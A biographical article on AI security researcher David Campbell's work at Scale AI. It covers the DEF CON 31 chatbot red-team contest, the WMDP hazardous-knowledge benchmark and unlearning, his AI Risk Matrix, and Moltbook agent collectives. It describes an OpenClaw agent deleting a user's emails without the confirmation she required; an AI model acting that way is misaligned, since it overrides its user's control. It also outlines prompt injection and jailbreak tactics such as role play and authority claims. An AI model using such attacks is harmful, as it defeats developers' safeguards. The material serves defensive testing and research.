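# David Campbell: his career in AI security and red teaming at Scale AI

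## From infrastructure engineering to AI security: posts and dates

David Campbell is an American software engineer who worked on AI security at Scale AI, a San Francisco company best known for supplying AI developers with training data, from November 2022 until some time in the first half of 2026. Before that, he spent more than a decade at technology companies building the internal tools, servers and security systems that other engineers rely on. At Scale he worked on the platform for a large public test of chatbots in 2023, co-wrote the WMDP benchmark (a test for hazardous knowledge in AI models) and devised the AI Risk Matrix, a scheme for classifying the risks of AI systems. This work makes him one of the early practitioners of AI red teaming. Much of the public information about him comes from biographies he supplied himself, so the dates and titles below need some checking against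 one another.

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. The name comes from Cold War military exercises in which a "red" team played the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed it for breaking into a client's networks on request. AI red teaming applies the same idea to AI models and the products built around them. In August 2023, at the DEF CON 31 hacker conference in Las Vegas, leading AI companies opened their large language models to the first public assessment of this kind, as Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House science office. The organisers, Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury, wrote in *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* that Scale AI built the platform.

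A large language model ("model" for short) is an AI model that is trained on text and answers written requests, so attackers can target it with text. The DEF CON contestants typed sentences, Michigan Public (2023) reported, where a hacker would normally use code or hardware. Often the aim is to get past a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and rules that developers use to stop it from giving harmful help. Another technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.

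Prompt injection is much more serious with agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as running code or using other software. A hijacked agent can delete files or send money, not just produce bad text like a hijacked chatbot. In a July 2026 working draft, the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2026), said that nobody knows how to secure such systems completely and that any input from a third party makes their behaviour untrustworthy. He described current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

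Scale AI came to red teaming, which involves paying people to attack a model, from the closely related business of paying people to grade a model's answers. According to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026), the company grew by providing the data and human evaluations that developers use to train leading models, and has more recently moved into building AI applications for businesses and governments, including the US Department of Defense.

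### Jobs before Scale AI

Two sources date Campbell's jobs to the month: Stackforce's *David Campbell*, an entry on a site that compiles professional profiles, and Lifeboat Foundation's *David Campbell*, a biography hosted by a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of new technology. They agree on every date they share, and Lifeboat omits only the six months at 24/7 Inc. Their agreement does less to confirm the dates than it might seem, since both probably rely on Campbell's own account.

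| Dates | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| March 2009 to May 2012 | Tellme Networks and Microsoft | Service Engineer |
| May to November 2012 | 24/7 Inc. | Senior Systems Engineer, Infrastructure Engineering |
| November 2012 to April 2015 | Nest Labs | Senior Software Engineer, Infrastructure Tooling |
| January 2014 to April 2015 | Google | Senior Software Engineer |
| April 2015 to June 2017 | Uber | Technical Lead Manager |
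| April 2018 to October 2019 | Uber | Staff Security Software Engineer |
| November 2019 to November 2022 | DoorDash | Staff Software Engineer |
| From November 2022 | Scale AI | Several titles |

Some entries in the list overlap because of company ownership. Microsoft bought Tellme, which made voice-recognition services for telephone lines, in 2007, two years before Campbell arrived. The Tellme and Microsoft entries have the same title and dates, so they are almost certainly one job. His move to 24/7 Inc., a customer-service technology company, may not have been an ordinary job change, because Microsoft transferred Tellme's automated customer-service business there in 2012 and many of the staff went with it.

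The same thing seems to have happened at Nest, which made internet-connected thermostats. Google announced its purchase of Nest in January 2014, the month Campbell's Google entry begins, and both entries end in April 2015. Lifeboat says he held the two posts "concurrently". The simpler reading is that he kept one job when Nest changed owners, though neither biography says so.

Campbell's early job titles were all in infrastructure. A service engineer keeps a running service available, and infrastructure tooling is the software that a company's own engineers use to build, test and release their products. During his first period at Uber, Campbell did technical work and managed a team. His job title first included "security" when he returned to Uber in April 2018, four and a half years before he joined Scale. His title at the food-delivery company DoorDash did not include the word, but Lifeboat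 describes the job as cybersecurity and cloud platform engineering, so he seems to have continued working in security.

In *David Campbell*, his profile on Sessionize, where conference speakers post their own biographies, Campbell says he shaped platform security and engineering culture at Uber, DoorDash and Nest through systems and practices that scaled to thousands of engineers. That may well be true, since he worked in infrastructure tooling, where one internal tool can reach a whole engineering department, but the claim rests on his word.

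Neither biography lists a paid post between June 2017 and April 2018. Both list him as a volunteer mentor from August 2017 to August 2020 at Fast Forward, an organisation that supports nonprofit technology startups. Lifeboat describes him working with five startups at a mentoring event hosted by the investment firm BlackRock, which sounds like a much smaller commitment than the three years of dates suggest.

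The jobs on the list cover less time than Campbell's conference biographies give him in Silicon Valley, which was "nearly 20 years" in 2024. By 2026 he was described as a "two-decade veteran". The listed jobs start in March 2009, about 15 years before the first description and 17 before the second. Either he leaves some earlier work off the list or he rounds up. Both biographies say he studied computer science at Drake University in Des Moines, Iowa, but neither includes a graduation date, which could settle the question.

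### Titles at Scale AI

Stackforce lists Campbell's latest title, Head of AI Security Research, for his whole time at Scale since November 2022, but dated conference pages show that he did not hold it throughout. His original title at Scale is not public.

Campbell's earliest dated title is from the summer of 2024. *The Important People*, the speaker list for Summercon, a long-running hacker convention in Brooklyn, lists him as Lead AI Risk Engineer, working on a red teaming platform. He used the same title in *Ignore Previous Instructions*, a talk at the Devnexus developer conference in March 2025.

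By then he also had another title, AI Risk Security Platform Lead, which he used for a DeveloperWeek workshop on 11 February 2025 (Campbell, 2025) and a keynote at the AI DevSummit in South San Francisco on 28 May (Campbell, 2025). The biography that AI DevSummit published for the same event gives his title as Lead AI Risk Engineer. Most likely the biography was reused, since the text is nearly identical at all three conferences, and an old title could have been left in from 2024. Alternatively, one title may have been his formal grade and the other a description of his work.

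Campbell's next title appears in *The AI Risk Matrix* (Campbell and Siegel, 2025), a post on Scale's blog dated 4 August 2025, which introduces him as "Scale AI Security Manager David Campbell". This could mean the AI Security Manager at Scale or a Security Manager at Scale AI. The first reading fits his other titles better. The difference matters a little because a security manager at an AI company might work only on protecting laptops and office networks.

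Within about two months, by October 2025, a Sessionize talk page gave Campbell's title as "Head of AI Security". The speaker list for ODSC AI East 2026, a data science conference, still used that title on 3 April 2026. "Head of AI Security Research" was in use during the same period. Lifeboat's biography uses this longer title and appears to date from between November 2025 and March 2026, because it mentions an industry group that Campbell joined in November and describes a March conference as upcoming.

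He probably moved up to a "head" title between August and October 2025, if the biographies were kept up to date. The two "head" titles look like different names for the same post. None of these pages gives the size of his team, which would be a better guide to his seniority than the wording of his titles.

### Alex Levinson, Summer Yue and Scale's new owners

Alex Levinson, who runs security at Scale, is one of two senior colleagues who come up repeatedly in connection with Campbell's projects. According to Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity Leaders to Watch in California's Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), Levinson joined Scale in 2020. Before that he had spent almost five years at Uber, starting as the first engineer on its security response team and later taking on wider duties, among them the company's red team. He was at Uber for most of Campbell's time there, including the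 18 months Campbell spent as a security engineer. No source shows whether the two worked together at Uber or whether Levinson had any part in hiring Campbell at Scale.

Levinson's title also varies between sources. Scale AI's 2024 webinar *A Red Team Approach to AI Security* lists him as Head of Security. *Alex Levinson*, a Black Hat MEA speaker page for a security conference whose dates match December 2025, lists him as Chief Information Security Officer. In April 2026, Security Boulevard still called him Scale's head of security.

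Summer Yue came from research. She worked on large models at Google, including Bard and Gemini, before joining Scale as Vice President of Research in November 2023, according to IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia. She led Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL), which the company describes as its frontier research effort. She left for Meta in July 2025 to work on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025).

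In March 2026, Fortune (2026) gave Yue's post at Meta as director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" when it covered an incident with OpenClaw, an AI agent. Yue had told the agent to confirm with her before acting, but it started deleting her inbox without doing so. It removed hundreds of emails, and she could not stop it remotely and had to step in physically, according to the incident summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). No attacker was involved, and the only restraint on the agent's access to her mailbox was a written instruction.

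It is not known who Campbell reported to. His titles would fit under either Levinson, who was in charge of security, or Yue, whose lab was in charge of model evaluation, including red teaming. Yue arrived a year after Campbell and left before he had a "head" title, so she could have been his manager for 20 months at most.

Scale's ownership and leadership changed during the same period. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta, though Fortune (2025) reported that he would keep a seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege then ran the company, which had more than 1,300 staff according to Axios, until Francis deSouza, a former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, took over. Dina (2026) gives deSouza's start date as 10 August 2026 in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*.

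### Leaving Scale AI

Campbell had left Scale AI by 25 June 2026, five weeks before the company announced deSouza's appointment. His Sessionize profile on that day described him as "the former Head of AI Security Research at Scale AI". This is the best available evidence of his departure, because he writes the profile himself and is unlikely to be wrong about it.

Working out how much earlier he left is harder. His author page on Scale AI's blog, *David Campbell*, lists two posts, the newer dated 2 February 2026. Stackforce's entry still shows the job as current, with running counts of three years and five months at Scale since November 2022 and five months in the industry group he joined in November 2025. Both counts run to about April 2026, when ODSC was still advertising him as Scale's Head of AI Security.

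In a copy from 4 June 2026, WeAreDevelopers' *David Campbell*, a speaker biography for a developer event, describes him in the present tense as leading AI security at Scale. This is weak evidence that he left in June or later, because speaker pages go stale. The page for one of his talks still had "Head of AI Security at Scale" on 1 July, six days after his main profile had changed to "former". Stackforce could also be out of date, if Campbell was slow to update whatever it copies from. A careful range for his departure is therefore February to late June 2026, with April or later somewhat more likely. No source gives the exact date or a reason.

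The description of that same talk, *Ignore Previous Instructions*, also describes his red teaming as past work. In it, Campbell says he "spent three years red teaming AI systems" for businesses and governments. The talk is about agents and reuses the title of an older talk of his.

It is mostly unclear what he has done since leaving Scale. Sessionize lists him for Summercon in July 2026 and for the AI Risk Summit in Half Moon Bay, California, in August. According to the profile, he is in Boston, helping companies "bridge the gap between rapid AI innovation and enterprise-grade safety". It names no new employer, and the description could fit a consultancy, a job or a job search. While he was still at Scale, according to Lifeboat, he took on two or three clients a quarter as an independent adviser, assessing AI systems before launch and running workshops for executives. This suggests he may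 now be advising full-time, but nothing public confirms it.

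## Two projects at Scale AI: the DEF CON test platform and the WMDP benchmark

The two best-documented projects of Campbell's time at Scale both date from his first year and a half there. In August 2023 Scale supplied the software for the public red teaming event at DEF CON 31, and in March 2024 it published the WMDP benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Scale's part in both is well established, but Campbell's is harder to determine because the evidence for his role at DEF CON comes from his biographies and the WMDP paper has 56 other authors.

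### The DEF CON 31 event

The organisers called the event the Generative Red Team challenge. Sven Cattell, the mathematician who founded the AI Village at DEF CON, describes its origins in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. He got the idea in 2022, when visitors to his stand at DEF CON 30 enjoyed breaking image generators. Some AI companies showed some interest, but they backed away after ChatGPT came out and people posted its failures widely online without warning OpenAI first. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel. Austin Carson, founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, revived the plan with a trial for 30 community college students at the SXSW festival in March. The White House science office liked it, and with its support the companies came back.

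The organisers also needed a safe place to keep the companies' API keys, which programs send with each request to identify the account. Anyone who steals a key can use the account. Ordinary keys would not have worked for the contest, because companies ban accounts that keep asking for harmful material and limit how many requests an account can make. Scale already stored suitable keys because most of the companies were its customers, and it used their keys for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers. At the end of February, Scale agreed to take part.

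About 2,500 people queued on the first day. Each participant received a registration code, sat at one of 156 Google Chromebooks, opened an account on Scale's platform and had 50 minutes to attack the models. The organisers' Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists 2,244 participants over two and a half days. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

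The format came from "capture the flag" contests, in which hackers pick problems from a board and score points for solving them. The organisers' data slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of all 21 challenges. The most popular challenge was to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. In another, the model played a company's systems administrator, and the participant played an employee who had to talk it into granting administrator rights. Some challenges had little to do with security in the usual sense, such as getting a model to do a sum wrong or to describe an ocean that doesn't exist.

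After picking a challenge, participants typed messages to a model without knowing which company had made it. Scott Kennedy, a security consultant, tried to get the credit card number by asking a model for every 16-digit number it had, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. The model replied that there were too many. When he asked for the ones starting with 4147, it produced what looked like a set of Visa card numbers.

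Participants who thought an attempt had worked submitted the whole conversation for grading. Independent judges awarded points for successful attempts, and a leaderboard showed the running totals. The judges sometimes disagreed. One challenge was to make a model assert that some group of people is less valuable than another, and one participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought this was a harmless remark about a profession, but Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the challenges, thought the model had ranked people, since "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly".

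Participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them, of which 2,702 passed. That is a pass rate of about 42%, although the figure on the slides is 45.39%. On average, each participant started nearly eight conversations and had just over one submission that passed.

These figures can't show which company had the safest model, because the organisers had agreed to keep the models anonymous and the companies had not entered comparable systems. Some supplied research models with little safety training, while others added extra layers of protection around the model, according to the event's transparency report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

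The length of the conversations is more informative. AI Village gives an average of 10.29 turns for all conversations and 8.68 for accepted submissions, and some of the best attacks that Cattell saw took a single turn. So wearing a model down over a long exchange was not the usual way to win. Part of the gap probably comes from people who were getting nowhere and kept typing. Cattell's advice to anyone running a similar event was to limit the number of turns in the easier challenges, so that participants would have to try many different openings. (The slides give a slightly different average of 9.40 messages, counting each question and each answer separately. They describe their figures as initial data, which may explain the difference.)

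The transparency report found that the most successful attacks looked much like ordinary use, such as asking the model to play a role or write a story, or sounding like an authority. One participant told a model that he was a historian with a PhD and kept insisting until it agreed that the First Amendment includes a "right to violence". The report warned that people who mean no harm also talk to chatbots this way and may accidentally prompt wrong answers.

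That raises some doubt about whether the event was red teaming. Mislove praised it for showing that outside red teaming can find bias and discrimination as well as security flaws. But in the abstract of a 2024 talk, reproduced by the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Cattell called the event "misnamed" because testing a model for bias involves no adversary. His standard would count the credit card challenge as red teaming, but not the incorrect sums.

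### Network faults and exposed passwords

The organisers reported that Scale's platform worked poorly on the conference network. DEF CON's network staff had said they would not slow the event's traffic if it stayed below 100 megabits per second. Traffic never exceeded 72, but the network was so congested that it kept losing packets of data. Early on the Friday, logins failed partway through, using up people's registration codes before the platform had created their accounts.

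Scale fixed this by switching the platform's web requests from PUT to GET. A PUT request carries its data in the body of the message, whereas a GET request usually carries it in the web address, so the change put participants' emails and passwords into web addresses, and from there into the organisers' security logs. Encryption protected the data on its way to Scale. The organisers promptly scrubbed the passwords from their logs, and Scale assured them that it had done the same.

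*DEF CON 31 AIV Post Mortem* (2024), an anonymous blog post replying to the retrospective, gives a different account of some of these events. It was written by someone who claims to have been one of the platform's primary maintainers. According to the post, the codes caused errors because several people had received the same one, and user details ended up in web addresses unintentionally. The network reportedly failed on Friday afternoon, parts of the page did not load, and the forms defaulted to sending GET requests.

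The second point is believable, because web forms do behave that way and it would be odd for engineers to choose such a well-known mistake. But it comes from the side that would otherwise be blamed, and neither account includes evidence that would settle the matter. According to the post, the platform handled 134,500 requests on the first day, and about 0.3% of them ended in a server error. That is a decent record for the servers, though it would not count requests that the network lost before they reached the platform.

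For the next contest, Cattell planned to run the platform on computers in the room, with only a small remote component to call the companies' models. Repeating a request after a lost packet would do no harm, so a failed login would not use up a code. The platform would be open source and use only a few hundred megabytes of data over a weekend, which a poor mobile connection could handle.

For the 2024 event, the organisers also replaced Scale's submission platform with one built from Crucible, a product of the red teaming company Dreadnode, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. Participants no longer won points for a single bad answer, which the organisers now considered a useful lead but not a proper evaluation. They had to show that a model misbehaved more often, or in more ways, than its documentation stated. One entrant, writing for the Georgetown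 University research centre CSET, described using 20 different prompts to show that the model would invent laws when asked for legal advice. The event drew 495 participants and 200 such reports, according to *To Err is AI* (2024).

### Campbell's part, and Discovery

Lifeboat says Campbell led the architecture of the DEF CON platform, which would mean he decided how its parts fitted together. No independent source confirms this. The organisers' retrospective does not name him, but that is weak evidence against the claim because its long list of acknowledgements identifies no one as a Scale employee. He is also not listed as an author of the transparency report, but that work was data analysis and did not require building the software. Scale AI's *Responsible AI with Scale Evaluation for the Public Sector* (2024) mentions the platform without naming anyone who worked on it.

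The claim is still plausible, because Campbell had been at Scale for nine months by then and had spent his career building roughly similar internal platforms. His 2025 AI DevSummit biography says only that he was "pivotal in developing" a red teaming platform, which could describe a leading engineer or one of several. If he did lead the architecture, he deserves credit for a system that served more than 2,000 people and shares responsibility for how its logins worked on a bad network.

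The claims about Discovery are even harder to check. According to his Sessionize profile, Campbell pioneered the platform, which it describes as one of the first and largest for AI red teaming, "deployed across governments and Fortune 100 companies". Lifeboat adds that customers used it to find weaknesses in AI systems before releasing them. Neither biography names a customer or explains how the software works, including whether it gave human testers a place to work, generated attacks automatically or did both.

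Scale did sell a similar service. Its June 2024 post describes Scale Evaluation, which tests the performance and safety of AI systems, and lists OpenAI and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office among the service's users. The post does not mention Discovery, which could have been the internal name for part of Scale Evaluation or a separate tool for particular clients.

It may also have grown out of the DEF CON platform. In the description of one of his talks, Campbell refers to "developing and deploying the largest generative red teaming platform to date", and the DEF CON event was called "generative red team". Scale AI had just built a platform for thousands of testers and would have had good reason to reuse it for paying customers. But Campbell's biographies list the two projects separately and never connect them, so this is only a guess.

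### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover less sensitive knowledge because publishing a direct test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon would give dangerous information to people who might misuse it. They serve as a proxy because a model that does well on them probably has more dangerous knowledge too.

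The team checked the questions in several rounds to keep dangerous material out. Subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the first release had 4,157 questions, more than half about cybersecurity. Later versions have fewer questions.

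The team also used the 122 biology questions it had held back to test the proxy. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, which supports the idea behind the benchmark, at least for biology.

The benchmark is also meant to measure unlearning, which means training a model to lose chosen knowledge. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and an attacker who gets past the refusal can extract it. If unlearning works, the knowledge is no longer in the model for an attacker to extract.

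Li and colleagues' first method, CUT, works on a model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers first told the model that it was a novice in a hazardous subject, then that it was an expert, and recorded the activations each time. Subtracting the second set from the first gives a direction that points towards ignorance of the subject. They then trained a copy of the model to reduce this quantity:

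total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is low when the copy's activations on hazardous text match the original model's activations shifted in the novice direction. The retain loss is low when the copy's activations on ordinary text, here from Wikipedia, match the original's with no shift. The number α sets the weight given to preserving ordinary knowledge.

The researchers tried CUT on two open models from 2023, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They left out chemistry because they were less sure the benefit would be worth the damage to general ability. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should score about 25%. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge.

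| Test | Zephyr-7B, before and after | Yi-34B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 65.5% → 29.3% | 76.3% → 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% → 24.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Both models' scores fell close to chance on the hazardous subjects and dropped little elsewhere. The best of three rival methods lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score only to 45.2% and reduced its MMLU score more. The knowledge also seemed to be gone rather than hidden, since simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. The researchers also ran an automated attack that searches for text that can break a model's safeguards. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though they tried it on just one question from each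 subject.

CUT removed too much, so the models also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. It also could not stop someone with a copy of an open model from training the removed knowledge back in. This second weakness is serious because unlearning would be most useful for open models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least monitor what people ask it.

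Those scores are now out of date, since both models are far behind the ones in use in 2026. Li and colleagues have kept updating the paper, and its eighth version is dated 26 November 2026. It still presents WMDP as both a test of hazardous knowledge and a benchmark for unlearning methods, but its summary names a later method, RMU, in place of CUT. The test is limited for current models because multiple-choice questions measure only what a model knows, while an agent that can work on a task for hours may be dangerous because of what it can do.

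Campbell is listed fortieth of the 57 authors in that version, Yue fourth and Levinson forty-second. This is the only publication that clearly lists all three, but such a long author list is weak evidence that they worked closely together. The version that Li and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 has 46 authors, including Campbell and Yue but not Levinson. The reason for the difference is not public.

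It is also unclear what Campbell contributed. Given his background, he may well have worked on the cybersecurity questions, but he could equally have helped with review or the software. Machine learning papers usually list the people who did most of the work near the front, which suggests that Yue and Daniel Berrios, the fifth author, contributed much more than Campbell did. Scale credits its announcement, *Introducing WMDP*, to Berrios.

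Lifeboat's biography wrongly says that the White House's executive order on AI "recognized" WMDP. President Biden signed that order in October 2023, more than four months before the benchmark came out. The 2024 paper cites the order in its opening sentence as a reason for building the test.

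## The AI Risk Matrix and the case for testing whole systems

Most of the DEF CON challenges in 2023 tested what a model would say. Campbell's AI Risk Matrix, introduced in May 2024, also covers who is asking and how much damage the system could do. Campbell and Siegel describe the original version as a two-axis grid. User intent runs from benevolent to hostile, and a request that sounds innocent can still have a hostile purpose. System responsibility runs from minor to catastrophic, depending on what people trust the system to do. Correcting grammar is near the minor end, while access to financial systems or code is far riskier.

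Both axes assume that a person asks and a model answers, which leaves out systems that take steps of their own. In August 2025 Campbell therefore added a third axis, model agency, with three tiers:

- **Tools** carry out tasks within set limits.
- **Agents** receive a goal and decide for themselves how to reach it, changing their plans as they go.
- **Collectives** are groups of agents that cooperate or compete with little or no human oversight, so the group may behave in ways that nobody designed.

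The tier depends on how a company deploys a model. A base model may be a tool, but the same model becomes an agent once it can browse the web and run code.

One example in the post is a bank's internal assistant, which reviews transactions, flags fraud and drafts messages to customers. Only authorised employees can use it. Campbell and Siegel class it as a tool but do not place it on the other two axes. The rest of this table applies their definitions to it.

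| Axis | The assistant as described | With web access and the ability to run code |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | Benevolent for most staff, hostile for a rogue employee | The same staff, but web pages can now bring in strangers' instructions |
| System responsibility | High, since it handles account data and might trigger a transfer | Higher if its code can reach other bank systems, about the same if the code runs in isolation |
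| Model agency | Tool | Agent |

The upgrade can move the assistant on all three axes at once, so they are not independent. The intent axis is ambiguous even before the upgrade. An honest employee might ask the assistant to summarise a support ticket in which an attacker has planted instructions. The user is benevolent but the instructions are hostile, and the matrix has no rule for which counts. A cautious assessor would go by the worst intentions of anyone whose text can reach the model, but then nearly every connected system would be placed at the hostile end, and the axis would no longer help to tell them apart.

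### Categories without a score

The published matrix sorts systems into categories but has no scores and no rule for combining its axes, so readers can't use it to determine whether a hostile user with a weak tool is worse than a well-meaning user with a powerful agent. It also omits likelihood, which a conventional risk matrix plots against severity. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View* plots likelihood against severity for 24 AI risks, using experts' estimates.

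Two assessors would probably classify a grammar checker the same way, but they might well disagree about the systems in the middle, because the post's own examples are hard to tell apart. For the agent tier, Campbell and Siegel imagine a health insurer with three agents, one reading customers' biometric data, one analysing behaviour and one adjusting premiums. For a collective, they imagine a supply chain in which one agent forecasts demand, another plans shipping and a third manages stock. Both are groups of interacting agents that can set off chain reactions. The definition of a collective adds that human oversight is minimal or absent, but the post does not say how much oversight the insurer's agents have.

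Some disagreement is normal in this field. CSET calls red teaming "highly subjective", and the DEF CON judges could not always agree on whether an answer was harmful. Written rules can reduce such disagreement. In November 2026, after Campbell had left, three of Scale's staff published the scheme they use to grade cyber misuse in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). Graders rate what the user asked for before they read the model's reply, since a harmless reply makes the request look innocent. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. The two ratings together give a grade of critical, high or medium. For example, a working security scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

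That scheme also starts from the user's apparent intent, so it partly resembles Campbell's first axis. It is much narrower, because it grades single conversations about one kind of misuse, but two graders using it are more likely to agree.

Campbell and Siegel's boldest claim in the August post is that, from a security perspective, "low risk no longer exists". They argue that models can now act, and that deception and strategic adaptation have become plausible, but they offer no data. The best support came four months later from Zou (2025), whose talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* described a public red teaming contest called Gray Swan Arena. Attackers succeeded against all of the roughly 50 agents they tried and caused 60,000 policy violations, about one for every 25 chats.

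This is strong evidence that determined people can break any agent, but it doesn't show that every agent is dangerous, because the harm depends on what the agent can reach. The claim also conflicts with the matrix, which still places grammar correction at its "minor" end. It would be more defensible to say that nobody should rate an agent as low risk just because its model usually behaves well.

### From the model to the system around it

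Campbell and Siegel argue that the greatest threats lie in the system around a model, and they call one example the "unlocked back door". Suppose a bank has trained its assistant to refuse every improper request for account data. That training only helps when the request goes through the model. If the bank's software fails to check who is connecting to it, an attacker may be able to get the data without using the model at all.

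The argument is sound, and security engineers would find it familiar. Even a perfect login check doesn't protect against hostile text in a support ticket that a legitimate employee opens, so the bank would have to test both the login check and how the system handles such text.

Some of Campbell's colleagues had made a broader version of this case a few months earlier in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025). They complained that the many conference papers on red teaming were not prioritising the right problems. Scale AI's summary of their paper distinguishes between the model, the product built on it and the system, which includes the product's users and surroundings. What counts as harmful depends on the product, so an answer that is dangerous from a medical adviser may be fine from a writing tool. The summary compares adding tools to a harmless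 model with mixing household cleaners that are safe on their own. Outside Scale, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) made a similar proposal to test both the model and the whole system across its development.

Campbell later recalled making his own version of this argument in October 2025, saying that red teaming should test a whole system's resilience, not just trick a model into saying a bad word. He almost certainly meant a post that Scale AI's *Company Updates & Technology Articles* dates to 27 October and credits to him, although his author page doesn't list it.

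In that post, on Scale AI's blog, Campbell argues that companies that look only for software bugs will miss how AI fails, including through misuse, leaked data and "drift", a gradual change in a model's behaviour. He recommends adversarial tests every month for high-risk systems and every quarter for the rest, combining automated attacks with human testers. He says companies should use the findings to retrain models and plan how to handle incidents. He also adds six "amplifiers" of risk to the matrix's three axes.

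The post departs less from model testing than his later description suggests. Its main examples are all bad outputs, including a grocery chatbot that recommended a dangerous mixture of cleaning products, and it advises companies to treat model behaviour as the target of attacks. Its strongest argument for testing whole systems is that security, product and machine learning teams have to share the work because none of them controls every part of the system.

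Campbell also writes there that residual risk, the risk left after a company has put its defences in place, "is not a single number" but a curve to track over time. That is sensible, but the matrix does not provide the numbers needed to plot such a curve. A company would need a separate measure, such as AIVSS, the scoring system Campbell was helping to develop.

His position on using one AI to police another is less clear. In August he and Siegel compared it to checking your appearance in a funhouse mirror, saying it amplifies and distorts existing problems. There is good reason to worry, because the AI filters that companies call guardrails are usually language models themselves, so attackers can fool them too. Apostol Vassilev, who works on AI security at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told Fortune (2026) that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile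 prompt.

Yet in the description of one of his talks, Campbell praises J2, a Scale project that uses AI to red team AI. The two positions are compatible, because an AI attacker is useful even if it succeeds only occasionally, while an AI guard has to succeed nearly every time. Campbell and Siegel also object to "simply" using one AI to police another, and that objection would still allow an AI monitor as one defence among several. Wang and colleagues take roughly that view, and recommend that red teams attack the monitor too.

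### Moltbook and the risk from collectives

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that later deleted Summer Yue's emails. The agents attracted attention by discussing their own nature and founding a lobster-themed religion. On 2 February, Campbell and Christina Q. Knight, who had also worked on the red teaming roadmap, called the site the first major proof of the collective tier "in the wild" (Campbell and Knight, 2026).

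Campbell and Knight argue that agents which read and answer one another create an environment that rewards some behaviour and discourages other kinds, although no one has chosen those rewards. Each agent might do its job properly while the group reinforces a false belief or floods a service with traffic. Testers could not list such failures in advance, because the failures would come from continuous interaction. Campbell and Knight therefore want methods that can test a system while it is changing.

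They also write that risk in a collective grows "geometrically with interactions" and not in line with the number of agents. The simplest way to check this is to count the pairs that could interact. Each of *n* agents can pair with *n* − 1 others, and halving the product avoids counting each pair twice:

number of pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950, so ten times as many agents make 110 times as many pairs. This growth is quadratic, which is much faster than linear but slower than geometric. Geometric growth would multiply the total by the same factor with each new agent, whereas an eleventh agent raises the number of pairs by 22% and a 101st by 2%. The number of possible groups of any size does grow roughly geometrically, since each new agent about doubles it. Campbell and Knight give no reason to think that risk follows either count.

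Possible pairs are also a poor guide to what happened on Moltbook. The 1.5 million agents that Campbell and Knight mention could form about 1.1 trillion pairs. But 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, collected 228,684 posts from the site's first two and a half weeks and found that they came from about 39,500 accounts. That is under 3% of 1.5 million, and it cuts the number of possible pairs to about 780 million. (Accounts that only commented would not appear in the data, so the true number of active agents was probably higher.)

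An analysis by Jing Wang found that 93% of those posts got no response, according to a Tech Policy article excerpted in beSpacific's *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*. Wang also found that agents changed little through contact with others, and that their behavior came mostly from their starting instructions and underlying models. Agents could read a post without answering it, so the reply rate understates their contact. But the feedback loops Campbell and Knight describe require agents to affect each other, and Wang's findings are evidence that they mostly did not.

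The post's description of the site as "No humans. No prompts." was wrong. 10a Labs explains that people write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting habits, and could also post through the agent's account themselves. It cites a researcher named Li, who estimated that humans may have influenced most of the active accounts. Wang counted 88 agents for every human owner, so 1.5 million agents would have belonged to about 17,000 people.

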